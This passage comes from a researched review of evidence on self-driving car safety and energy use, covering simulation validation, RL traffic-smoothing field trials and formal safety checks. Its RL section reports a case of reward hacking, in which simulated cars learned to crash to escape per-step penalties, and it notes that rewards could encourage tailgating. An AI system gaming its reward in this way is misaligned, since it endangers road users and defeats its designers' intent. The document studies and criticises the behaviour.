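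They also tested a real Lincoln running Autoware among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. About 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other were enough, roughly 100,000 times fewer than ordinary sampling would need. But these tests used a simplified traffic model, and the car received the virtual vehicles' positions wirelessly instead of detecting them with its sensors.

Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that it gives the same result on average as their ordinary simulated traffic. This doesn't show that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. Liu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, have since checked one aspect of that resemblance. Their simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021, and a similar mix of crash types. This is a good match, but a modeller can adjust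 a simulation to fit past data. It also doesn't show how people behave around a driverless car.

### Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes

Another approach is to simulate real crashes with the software in place of one of the drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), examined all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed those with usable records, without knowing who would use the results or why. The Waymo researchers then excluded roles such as motorcyclists and lorry drivers, and roads with limits above 45 mph, which left 72 crashes and 91 roles for their software to take over.

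In 52 of these roles, the original driver had initiated the crash, for example by running a red light or drifting out of lane. Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes. This is less impressive than it sounds, since any competent automated car should stop at a red light.

The other 39 roles, in which the driver had to respond to someone else's mistake, are a better test of driving skill. The software avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. The remaining three were unchanged, and in all of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Scanlon and colleagues ran every case five times and kept the worst result. They also assumed that the other driver would do nothing to avoid the crash, which usually makes the test harder.

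A follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), used 16 conflicts from the same crashes to compare Waymo's software with the model of a sober, always-attentive driver. The software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and the model prevented 10. A difference of two is very weak evidence by itself, though the software also reduced the risk of serious injury more (93% compared with 84%). The model starts from the speed Waymo's software chose, so the comparison can't show whether a careful person would have approached more slowly, as in the Santa Monica crash.

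A collection of human crashes also contains only situations in which human drivers failed, so it leaves out those that people handle easily but an automated car might not, such as a closed freeway ramp. The reconstructions can show how many human crashes the software might prevent, but not how many new ones it might cause. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the crashes they reconstructed may not represent the ones an automated fleet would have.

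### The Waymo World Model

A world model is a neural network trained to generate what happens next in a scene. Waymo announced one in February 2026, based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a huge and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or replay a real drive with the car taking a different route. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings tend to fail when the car goes too far from the recorded path.

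Waymo's model can generate scenes that the fleet has never recorded, including a tornado and an elephant in the road. These scenes are hard to validate because Waymo has no real lidar recordings of them for comparison. Waymo told Axios that its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date, but its announcement gives no figures.

One demonstration scene showed a residential street under floodwater. Two months later, a Waymo car drove into real floodwater, which led to a recall. The simulated water may have been realistic, but generating a hazard only helps if engineers test the car against it on the right kinds of road and the simulated car makes the same mistakes as the real one.

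In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, called it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build and to validate world models. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asked where the ground truth was when "you have AI talking to AI".

### What Waabi's 99.7% measures

Waabi, a self-driving vehicle company whose tests include autonomous trucks, has published a figure for how closely its simulator matches the road. Its founder and chief executive, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes a paired test. A vehicle drives through a real situation, and Waabi builds a digital copy with the same road, weather and road users. The same software release then drives through the copy in closed loop, typically for tens of seconds. Waabi compares the vehicle's two paths:

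Realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports an average score of 99.7% for how closely the vehicle's simulated path matched its real one. The score doesn't measure how often the simulator predicts crashes correctly, or directly compare the movements of other road users. Waabi designed and ran the test and calculated the result itself.

Urtasun makes a good case for comparing individual situations instead of overall statistics. A vehicle might brake hard equally often in simulation and on the road, but brake for pedestrians that aren't there in simulation and for scraps of tyre on the road. The overall statistics would match even though the simulator had reproduced none of the real mistakes.

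But she goes much too far in calling the score "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully reproduces real driving. Her article doesn't give the number of situations tested, and its five examples are routine lane changes and merges. An average can also hide a serious mismatch. If 99 situations scored 99.9% and one scored 80%, the average would still be 99.7%. The article also doesn't specify what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, an error of 0.3% over 500 metres is 1.5 metres. That hardly matters along the road, but sideways it could put a truck partly in the next lane.

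Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025) that matching simulated and real paths across very many situations would basically prove that simulation was no different from reality. This might work for ordinary driving, but for crashes the company would need real ones to compare with the simulated ones, and it can't ethically stage them on public roads.

### Errors that matter most in emergencies

Simulators can get the sensors, the vehicle's movement or other people's behaviour wrong. Small errors of each kind often cancel out in ordinary driving because the car keeps correcting its course, but in an emergency it may not have time to do so.

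Suppose, for example, that a simulated car can slow by 8 metres per second every second, but the real car can slow by only 7. Braking fully from 54 km/h, the simulated car stops in about 14 metres, while the real car is still moving at 19 km/h after the same distance. The error would hardly matter in a gentle stop at a traffic light, because neither car needs its full braking power.

Errors in simulated sensors can turn a collision into a near miss by making the car detect a pedestrian slightly earlier than it would on the road. Some tests leave out the sensors. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of everything around it, so their crash rate excludes any crash caused by failing to detect something.

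Human emergency reactions are probably the hardest part to model, because recordings contain few of them. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares simulated crashes with real ones, in which people mostly respond by braking. Its simulator reproduced the sequence of noticing the danger, reacting and colliding better than competing methods. If a simulated driver swerves where a real one would brake, the simulation can produce a crash that would not have happened or miss one that would, so these errors can bias the crash rate in either direction.

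Importance sampling makes simulator errors matter more because it concentrates the test on emergencies, where the simulator is based on the least data. But some rare cases are not sensitive to small errors. For example, a car that stops at a red light avoids a collision there even if the simulator models its tyres slightly wrong.

Companies can remove some of the simulation error by using a real vehicle. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a real truck driving on a track while a computer inserts simulated road users into its camera and lidar data. The truck's brakes and tyres are real, but a model still determines how the other road users react.

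### When one model drives, simulates and judges

Waymo says that its Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from one foundation model. Suppose the Driver mishandles a certain hazard once in 1,000 encounters, and the Critic misses one in 100 of the Driver's mistakes. A mistake would go unnoticed once in 100,000 encounters if these failures are independent, but the rate could be once in 1,000 if the same gap in the foundation model causes both.

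RL makes the problem worse when developers train and test the policy in the same simulator. For example, in a test with the Tartu simulator's pedestrians, the policy's habit of passing behind them would count as safe.

Waymo replies that a strong Critic stops the Driver from "grading its own homework". Besides the onboard checking layer, the company relies on human experts in its release decisions. It also accepts that there is "no substitute" for driverless miles. Genie 3 may help too, since its training videos went far beyond the fleet's recordings. However, Waymo doesn't explain in its announcement how Genie 3 fits together with the foundation model.

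The real driving is the best part of this reply, because a collision happens whether or not the Critic would have predicted it. But Waymo gets road data on a new release only after its cars are using it. Before then, it could reduce the circularity by having an outside group test the policy in a simulator built from different data and models. Agreement between the two simulators would still be weaker evidence than agreement with real driving.

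### Predicting crash rates in advance

A company could validate its simulator most convincingly by publishing a predicted crash rate before releasing its software, then comparing the prediction with what happened. Suppose Waymo's simulator predicted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for a new release, or about 35 crashes over three months and 52 million miles. If the prediction was right, the count would usually fall between about 24 and 47, given random variation. If the true rate was double the prediction, there would be about 70 crashes, and the error would be obvious.

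Predicting that next quarter will resemble the last one doesn't require a simulator, though. A harder test would be to predict the rate in a new city, or the change caused by a major retraining. Predictions for each type of crash would be better still, but the counts would be small. At its current rate, Waymo would have only about three injury crashes between vehicles at intersections in those three months, and deaths are too rare to check this way.

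None of the simulation studies described above published a crash rate for a future release and then checked it on the road. Liu and colleagues matched past human crashes, Waabi matched vehicle paths, and Feng and colleagues matched one simulation with another.

Waymo's reconstructions come closest to testing simulation against later driving, because they preceded almost all of its driverless miles. In the 2021 simulations, the software did very well at intersections, and the only crashes it left unchanged were those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. The later road record has the same pattern, with a much larger reduction in injury crashes at intersections than in rear-end crashes. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but the pattern was easy to guess without a simulator.

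## Energy use: field trials, models and side effects

In November 2022, researchers put speed controllers trained by RL into nearly 100 cars on a Tennessee freeway to see whether fuel savings found in simulation would appear in real traffic. The savings were expected to come from damping stop-and-go waves. When one driver slows slightly, the driver behind reacts late and brakes a little harder, and so does the next. If each driver's dip in speed is 5% bigger than the one ahead, a dip of 1 mph grows to more than 11 mph fifty cars back. Further back, cars may stop completely even though nothing is blocking the road.

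A stop-and-go wave travels backwards along the road, and every car that passes through it burns fuel to regain the speed it lost by braking. A car can absorb the wave by leaving a gap and driving at the average speed of the traffic. The gap grows when the car ahead speeds up and shrinks when that car brakes. The car absorbing the wave covers the same distance in the same time with much less braking, and the drivers behind have a steadier car to follow.

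### One car on a ring road

An experiment by Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), reported in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, drew wide attention to the idea. They had 21 or 22 cars drive round a 260-metre ring and told the drivers to close any gap that opened. Stop-and-go waves appeared within three minutes in every run. The researchers then changed how one car's speed was chosen, while everyone else drove as before.

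| How the one car chose its speed | Fuel with waves (litres per 100 km) | Fuel in the best controlled interval | Change in fuel | Change in traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set speed, unless the gap gets too small | 24.6 | 14.1 | −43% | +14% |
| Trained human holding a steady speed | 21.8 | 17.0 | −22% | +10% |
| Its own recent average speed, adjusted for the gap | 29.0 | 20.9 | −28% | −3% |

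None of these methods involved learning. The two automatic ones were short hand-written formulas, and the human needed only a speedometer and some practice.

The 43% saving comes from the most favourable comparison available, between the best 55 seconds of control and 47 seconds with a strong wave. Over the whole time the controller was on, the cars averaged about 16.4 litres per 100 km, a saving of a third. In the last 104 seconds, after the controller was turned off, they averaged 17.4 litres per 100 km. Consumption stayed this low partly because the wave took time to grow back. Compared with those last 104 seconds, the saving was only about 6%.

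*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) reports that waves on the ring were also about ten times as closely spaced as those on a real freeway. The experiment is good evidence that one car in 21 can damp a wave, but it doesn't reliably show how much fuel this would save elsewhere.

### Training controllers for Interstate 24

The freeway trial was part of CIRCLES, a project run by several American universities with carmakers. The project hoped for energy savings of at least 10%, according to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page. Lichtlé, Wu and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested a learned controller on four Toyotas on the same road, Interstate 24 near Nashville.

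The team trained its controllers in a one-lane simulator. The front car replayed a real drive on Interstate 24. Behind it came one car under RL control and 24 simulated human drivers, whose settings made waves grow as they do in real traffic. The training method was PPO, which Gigaflow also used. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that chose the car's acceleration directly. It trained in about six hours on 90 processors, with this reward at each step:

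r = −0.06 × (average fuel use of the 25 cars) − 0.02 × (acceleration)² − 0.6 × [1 if the gap is outside its limits, otherwise 0] − 0.005 × (time gap)

The time gap is the distance to the car ahead divided by the car's speed. (The last term applies only above a small distance and speed.)

Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) needed several attempts to find a reward that worked, as they report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*. Their first version penalised only the car's own fuel use and acceleration. The simulated cars learned to crash, because every step of driving incurred a penalty and crashing prevented further ones. The next version gave a point for each step and penalised gaps outside the limits, but the crashes continued. Even when the controlled car saved fuel, the traffic's total fuel use did not fall.

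The crashes stopped when the researchers counted the fuel used by all 25 cars and trained over a longer horizon. The traffic's miles per gallon then rose by 20% in simulation. The controlled car stayed as far behind the car ahead as the limits allowed, until the researchers added a small penalty on the gap.

### What the controllers could change

People steered the cars throughout the trial. In the version most of them used, the learned controller could change only two settings of the factory cruise control, the speed and the following gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds). The factory system controlled acceleration and braking. Other software kept the requested speed between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average over the past second, and always between 20 and 73 mph.

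The controller received a signal if there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, but not the distance to it. Leaving out the distance let the team use many more cars. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, the project's overview, describes a central planner that sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network. The planner relied partly on commercial traffic data that were about three minutes old.

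These limits were sensible, but they make the trial weak evidence about a driving policy with full control of a car. A safety case for the trial cars could have relied mainly on the factory cruise control and the human driver.

In simulations where 4% of the cars had the learned controller, it cut fuel use by 17 to 23% in traffic with stop-and-go waves and by about 3% at a bottleneck. It saved nothing in free-flowing traffic. The best hand-designed alternatives saved less in the waves (12 to 15%) but more at the bottleneck (4 to 5%).

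Other drivers can reduce the savings by moving into the gap. When Lichtlé and colleagues added lane changes to their simulation of the acceleration version, the improvement in miles per gallon on one recorded drive fell from 17% to 8%. Over six drives it ranged from 6% to 15%.

### What happened on the freeway

On Monday of the test week, more than 80 cars ran ordinary cruise control. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. The learned controllers ran from Wednesday to Friday, but the central planner was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday.

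Each morning, 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the freeway recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks. The researchers estimated each vehicle's fuel use from its type, speed and acceleration.

The trial's biggest weakness is that nobody knows how the traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. Jang and colleagues considered the days too different to compare, so they compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car. Vehicles close behind a controlled car had steadier speeds and lower instantaneous fuel use. In the slower traffic, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29% lower within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres.

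Jang and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and they have other possible explanations. The vehicles close behind were also driving more slowly, and a slower car usually burns less fuel per second even if it burns just as much per mile. Traffic density could also produce the pattern. If one car in 50 is controlled, controlled cars are about 1 kilometre apart in dense traffic with 20 metres per car, but 3 kilometres apart in light traffic with 60 metres per car. Vehicles far behind a controlled car are therefore more likely to be in light traffic, whatever the controllers do.

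Ji and colleagues report an energy saving of 12 to 16% from the field data. This range is a rough estimate because there was no proper comparison group. The team could have got a much firmer estimate by randomly switching the controllers on and off for blocks of time over many mornings.

It is also unclear how much the learning mattered. One of the 100 cars used a hand-designed controller during the same week, and *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that this single car dissipated a stop-and-go wave in dense traffic.

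### How much fuel smoothing could save

To estimate the possible savings, Ji and colleagues used nine weeks of weekday-morning data from the same cameras. For each of more than 500,000 reconstructed drives, they calculated a smoother drive with the same start, finish and travel time that never fell more than 0.1 miles (about 160 metres) behind the original. This would have cut a passenger car's carbon dioxide emissions, and so its fuel use, by 9.8 to 14.1% on average, depending on the lane. Falling no more than 32 metres behind would have saved 6 to 11%. Heavy trucks could have saved 26 to 32%.

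The calculation assumes that the car knows in advance what the traffic will do, which no real controller does. It also covers only drives that averaged less than 50 mph. So a saving of 12 to 16% across all the traffic, with only 1 to 3% of cars controlled, would be surprisingly large. A saving that large is more believable for the vehicles just behind a controlled car. If a driver burns a quarter of their fuel in this kind of traffic, a 12% saving there cuts their total fuel use by only 3%.

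Reports of larger savings usually involve cars that receive information from beyond their own sensors. Argonne National Laboratory's *V2I Energy Savings on Track* reports that cars using data from roadside infrastructure consumed up to 25% less fuel than human-driven cars, and *Energy-Efficient Maneuvering of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports savings of 30% for a plug-in hybrid. A policy wouldn't achieve the same savings on roads that don't supply the data.

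### Computers, empty cars and extra trips

The learned controller in the trial cars needed so little computing that it ran on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. A driverless car has to process camera, lidar and radar data continuously, which takes far more power. Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman of MIT estimated in *Data Centers on Wheels* (2023) that running 840-watt computers in a billion driverless cars, each driving an hour a day, would produce about as much greenhouse gas as the world's data centres did then. *The Magnificent Seven Challenges and Opportunities in Domain-Specific Accelerator Design* (2024) cites this line of work as a reason to design more efficient chips for cars.

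The computer draws power for as long as the car is on, so it uses more energy per kilometre at low speeds. Suppose an electric car uses 160 watt-hours per kilometre and smoother driving saves 10%, bringing it down to 144. At an average of 100 km/h, an 840-watt computer adds about 8 watt-hours per kilometre, so the car still uses about 5% less energy than it would without automation. At 30 km/h, a more typical city average, the computer adds 28 watt-hours per kilometre, and the car uses 7 or 8% more energy than it would without automation.

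Slower trips can also reduce energy savings. *Energy-Aware Lane Planning for Connected Electric Vehicles in Urban Traffic* (2025) compared two ways of saving energy in a test with a real electric car in simulated traffic. Both used almost the same energy to move the car. But one cut total consumption by 24%, while the other cut it by only 7% because its trips took longer, so the car's other equipment ran for more time.

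People may also travel more when they don't have to drive. If automation saves a share *s* of the energy per mile, total energy use is back where it started when mileage grows by

m = s / (1 − s)

| Energy saved per mile | Extra miles that cancel the saving |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |

Nearly half of the recent miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis in California carried no passenger, Hatlestad reported. If exactly half are empty, each passenger mile takes two miles of driving, and the car would have to use 50% less energy per mile to match someone driving themselves the same distance. Robotaxis compare better with ordinary taxis, which also drive some of their miles empty. Replacing a petrol car with an electric robotaxi may still save a lot of energy, but most of that saving comes from the electric motor, so a human-driven electric car would provide it too.

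There is much less evidence on how many extra trips people would take. The Interstate 24 trial couldn't measure this because the team recruited drivers to go round fixed routes. Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby, in *Help or hindrance?* (2016), estimated that automation could cut the energy used by road transport by nearly half or nearly double it, depending on which effects dominate. That range comes from scenarios, not observed behaviour, but it is too wide to assume that a saving per mile will become a saving overall.

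### Following distance and braking

Driving that saves energy is often safer too. On the ring road, the best controller cut hard braking from 8.6 events per vehicle per kilometre to 0.1. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) describes an automated car that used advance information to cancel a wave of sharp braking before it reached another vehicle. This cut fuel use by 14 to 18% and could greatly reduce the risk of rear-end collisions.

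But a reward that combines fuel with other goals can also encourage risk. Lichtlé and colleagues' formula allows a following gap of 1 to 6 seconds at 30 metres per second. The fuel term rewards a long gap when there are traffic waves to absorb, while the last term always rewards a shorter one. No term specifically rewards a two-second gap, so in steady traffic, where hanging back saves little fuel, the formula encourages the car to close up towards one second.

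A more accurate fuel model could make tailgating worse. Driving close behind another vehicle reduces air resistance, but the project's fuel models depend only on speed, acceleration and slope, so its cars had no such reason to tailgate. A developer who added air resistance to improve the model would unintentionally reward following too closely.

Very long gaps have their own risks. Ji and colleagues note that in earlier field experiments, other drivers cut into the gaps and impatient drivers tailgated the controlled car.

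For braking, the conflict depends on how early the car can detect the hazard. Under the squared penalty, braking at 3 metres per second squared is penalised four times as heavily per second as braking at 1.5, but it stops the car in half the time, so the total penalty is twice as high. This encourages the car to slow early and gently when it detects a queue far ahead, which is also the safer choice. When something falls off a lorry just in front, the same penalty discourages the hard braking the car needs. The formula has no separate penalty for a collision, and the simulated car relied on a fixed rule that overrode the policy and braked when the gap became too small.

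A policy can also save fuel simply by driving slowly. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the project's low-speed controller cut fuel use by 25 to 29% but also cut average speed by 28 to 34%. On a real freeway, a car going that much slower than the traffic around it could easily cause a crash. The team therefore switched to another controller above 60 mph, which avoided the slowdown but gave up the fuel saving.

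The Interstate 24 trial was far too short to show how its controllers affected safety. If 100 cars had each driven for three hours at 40 mph on all three mornings, they would have covered 36,000 miles. Human drivers would average about 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, even at the rate in Waymo's benchmark for city streets.

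## Mathematical guarantees and checks that run in the car

The simulated cars in the Interstate 24 project relied on a fixed rule that overrode the learned policy and braked when the gap became too small. Because such a rule is a short formula, an engineer can prove what it does without driving a million miles to find out. But every proof rests on assumptions, such as how hard the car can brake or what other drivers will never do, and it applies to the road only where they hold.

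### Limiting average harm during training

Ordinary RL combines safety and progress in one reward, so the size of the collision penalty determines how much risk the policy accepts. A constrained Markov decision process separates the two. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of RL's loop of states, actions and rewards.) Each step has a cost *c*ₜ as well as a reward, and training looks for the policy with the highest

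E[Σ γᵗrₜ], subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

If a collision has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, *d* is the average number of collisions allowed per trip. The developer can therefore state the acceptable risk directly, instead of guessing a penalty that will produce it. Training usually subtracts a penalty, λ times the cost, from the reward. The program adjusts λ automatically, raising it while the average cost is above *d* and lowering it while the average cost is below *d*.

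A limit on the average doesn't limit the risk of any single trip. Suppose pulling out at once from behind the parked van has a 1% chance of a collision, waiting has none, and the limit *d* is one collision in 1,000 trips. Pulling out at once earns more reward (9.9 against 7.29), so the best policy under this constraint does so on a random one in ten trips and waits on the rest. It averages one collision per 1,000 trips, which meets the limit, but one passenger in ten faces ten times that risk. A policy could also meet the limit by crashing every time at a junction that appears in one trip in 1,000 and never crashing anywhere else.

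Limiting the average unsafe time per trip also limits how common bad trips can be. If the policy may spend an average of at most 1 second per trip too close to the car in front, at most one trip in ten can include 10 seconds or more of this. The average covers simulated trips, so the limit carries over to the road only if the simulator has the right mix of traffic. If the limit is instead a collision rate near that of human drivers, the training program would also need hundreds of thousands of 5-kilometre trips just to estimate whether the policy meets it.

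### Proofs about a trained network

Network verification checks a condition for every input in a region, including inputs that no tester has tried. Suppose a network with two neurons takes the car's distance *x* from the middle of its lane, between −1 and 1 metre, and outputs the strength of the steering correction as max(*x*, 0) + max(−*x*, 0). The goal is to prove that this never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that bounds each output separately can only show that the sum is at most 2. It then splits the region at *x* = 0. The first neuron outputs 0 when *x* is negative and the second outputs 0 when *x* is positive, so the sum is at most 1 in both halves, which proves the condition for the whole region.

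The leading tools combine bounding and splitting in this way, but the number of cases can double with every neuron that might be either on or off.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. It proved 1,982 of them and refuted 1,182 by finding an input that broke the condition. That is a success rate of 94%, but the size of the input region varied enormously:

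| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each proof |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers for simple machines, with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set bounds, described by 2 to 6 numbers |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 flight measurements |
| Object recognition for indoor robots | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera movements as small as 0.01 mm |
| General image recognition | 138 million | Changes to one image, from a single pixel to all of them |

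A verifier can cover a wide range of inputs when the network has only a handful of them. With camera images, it can cover only slight variations on one picture. A guarantee limited to camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre would not cover normal driving, because a car's camera shakes by more than that on any road. Network size is another limit. The largest network in the 2025 verification competition had 138 million parameters, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, the teacher model from which carmakers can distil driving policies, is more than 200 times as large.

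One of the 2026 benchmarks was closer to driving, with 50 conditions for a single adaptive cruise control network. Refuted conditions in such a benchmark may be more useful than proved ones, because each comes with a specific input that engineers can examine.

An engineer also has to write each condition as a formula about inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to write "there is a pedestrian ahead" as a formula about pixels. Another benchmark avoids this problem by putting an image generator in front of the network under test. Five numbers control the image, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. The verifier checks that the network estimates the distance correctly, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

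The verifiers can be wrong too. One tool in the 2026 competition gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. The runner-up gave none and settled 3,108 cases. Two researchers had built it in two months by having the AI tool Claude Code write the software. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

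### From one decision to a whole trip

A proof about one decision doesn't show that a whole trip is safe, because each decision changes the situation in which the car makes the next one. To cover a trip, a verifier has to combine the network with a model of the car's motion and track the set of positions the car could reach at each step. The verifier usually can't represent this set exactly, so it uses a simpler, slightly larger shape that contains the set, and the excess accumulates. If each step makes the shape 10% wider than necessary, after 30 steps it is 17 times too wide and overlaps obstacles that the car would never touch. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods often had this problem.

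Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce it by linking all the steps in one calculation, so that the verifier tracks how the position at each step depends on the one before. But they still call scalability the central obstacle and say that current tools do not yet handle the network sizes of autonomous systems. Tools that search through combinations of cases don't scale to large networks, and tools that pass bounds from one step to the next lose too much precision. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that for RL it is also hard to build a correct simplified model of the environment, which a proof of the policy's safety requires.

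Another kind of proof covers trips of any length. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce it with a toy car whose position *p* must stay above 0. The controller picks a new velocity *v* at least every *T* seconds, and may only pick one for which

p + Tv > 0

If the car starts in a safe position, it is still in one when the controller next chooses, and the same argument applies to every later choice. Prebet and colleagues proved a more realistic version of this result for two cars in a single lane, where the automated car's reaction time and braking power can vary within limits. They used KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about software that controls moving objects.

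The formula derived from this proof doesn't depend on how the policy works. A car can use it to check each action while driving, and an engineer can use it to verify a trained network in advance. Prebet and colleagues used it to check two networks trained by RL in a highway simulator, and found numerous situations in which the networks chose actions that violated it. This happened partly because the simulator didn't match the written specification on which the proof was based. The same mismatch could occur at any company where separate teams maintain the simulator and the safety rules.

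### Shielding

If a separate component blocks every unsafe action, the car can be safe without any proof about its network. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call this component a shield. They construct it before training:

1. Write the safety rule in a logic that can describe sequences of events, for example that the car never enters an occupied space.
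2. Build a simplified model of the surroundings with a finite number of states. It must allow everything that could really happen.
3. Treat driving as a game in which the surroundings may make any move the model allows. Start with all the states that obey the rule, delete those from which no action is certain to stay within the set, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. During training and driving, allow only actions that are certain to keep the car within the remaining set.

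The third step makes the shield act early enough. Suppose a car is moving at 3 squares per time step towards a wall 4 squares ahead, and can change its speed by 1 at each time step. If it holds its speed, it will be 1 square from the wall, and its next move will be at least 2 squares even if it brakes, so it will crash. If it brakes now, it moves 2 squares, then 1, and then stops just short of the wall. The shield therefore blocks the car from holding its speed, although that move would not itself hit anything.

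A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the policy's chosen action when that action is unsafe. In the second case, the training program may credit the unsafe choice with the reward that the replacement earned. Training then doesn't discourage that choice, so the shield has to stay on permanently. A good test result for the shielded car is therefore no evidence that the policy drives safely without the shield.

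Alshiekh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car learning to drive round a block without hitting the walls. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In a separate test with a robot on a grid, they replaced the shield with a large penalty for unsafe actions, and the robot never reached the highest reward. This fits the earlier finding that very large collision penalties make it hard to learn to drive at all.

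Traffic is harder to model than walls because it moves. If each of ten cars can be in any of 100 places, there are 10²⁰ combinations of positions, even without their speeds. Researchers still mostly test shields in small worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates most of the work and compares training with shields of different strictness to training without a shield, but its examples are a slippery cliff and a pursuer on a grid.

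Distelzweig and colleagues made the most relevant comparison in realistic traffic. Their RL policy had a much better collision score as the checked fallback in a rule-based planner than by itself. But the rules controlled the car most of the time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the check. The planner's one-second forecast is also far from a proof of safety, because a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² needs five seconds to stop.

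### Reachable sets

A reachable-set check works with continuous positions and doesn't need a table of every traffic situation. At each moment, it calculates everywhere each nearby road user could get to, given limits on speed and acceleration, and checks that the car's planned movement avoids those areas. The plan must also end in an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, that avoids them. If the plan passes, the car carries out the first part and repeats the check. If no new plan passes, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the last plan that did.

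Suppose a pedestrian is standing 3 metres from the car's path and could walk at up to 2 m/s, so she could be in the path after 1.5 seconds. A car 20 metres away at 10 m/s can stop within 12.5 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s², so the check lets it drive on. At 12.5 metres, the car must either start braking or continue past her. It would need 1.7 seconds to get its whole length of 4.5 metres past her, so the check makes it brake, even if she doesn't intend to cross. If the check assumed a top walking speed of 1.5 m/s, the car could continue, but it could then hit someone who steps out at 2 m/s.

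The calculation has to finish many times a second. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) speeds up the slowest part of the check by training a neural network to output the reachable set directly. If the network outputs a set that is slightly too small, the check may approve a maneuver that leads to a collision, so the original guarantee no longer applies until someone verifies the network as well.

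### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function *h* measures how far the car is from the edge of the safe region. It is positive inside the region and zero at the edge. The check allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The car may approach the edge, but must do so ever more slowly as *h* shrinks, so *h* never becomes negative. If the policy proposes an action that breaks this condition, the check substitutes the closest action that satisfies it.

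Take a car approaching a stationary queue at speed *v*, with a gap *g* and brakes that can deliver a deceleration of *b*. A suitable barrier function is the gap minus the braking distance, h = g − v²/(2b). Putting this into the condition gives a limit on the car's acceleration:

acceleration ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With *v* at 20 m/s, *b* at 4 m/s² and α at 0.5 per second, the braking distance is 50 metres. At a gap of 90 metres, *h* is 40 and the acceleration limit is zero, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 60 metres, *h* is 10 and the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more. When *h* reaches zero, it must brake at the full 4 m/s². The intervention is gradual, whereas a shield either allows or blocks an action, and this suits a policy that controls steering and braking continuously. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites 2019 work by Cheng and colleagues that combined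 barrier functions with RL for this kind of control.

The hard part is finding a suitable *h*. A simpler choice, such as the gap alone, would fail because a car can't change its speed instantly. The function must also allow for the weakest braking the car might have. If rain reduces *b* from 4 to 3, the braking distance rises to 67 metres, and a car still using the original value could brake too late.

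### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of five rules meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash. The paper came from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. Under the rules, the car must not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others don't give it. It must also take care where visibility is limited and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

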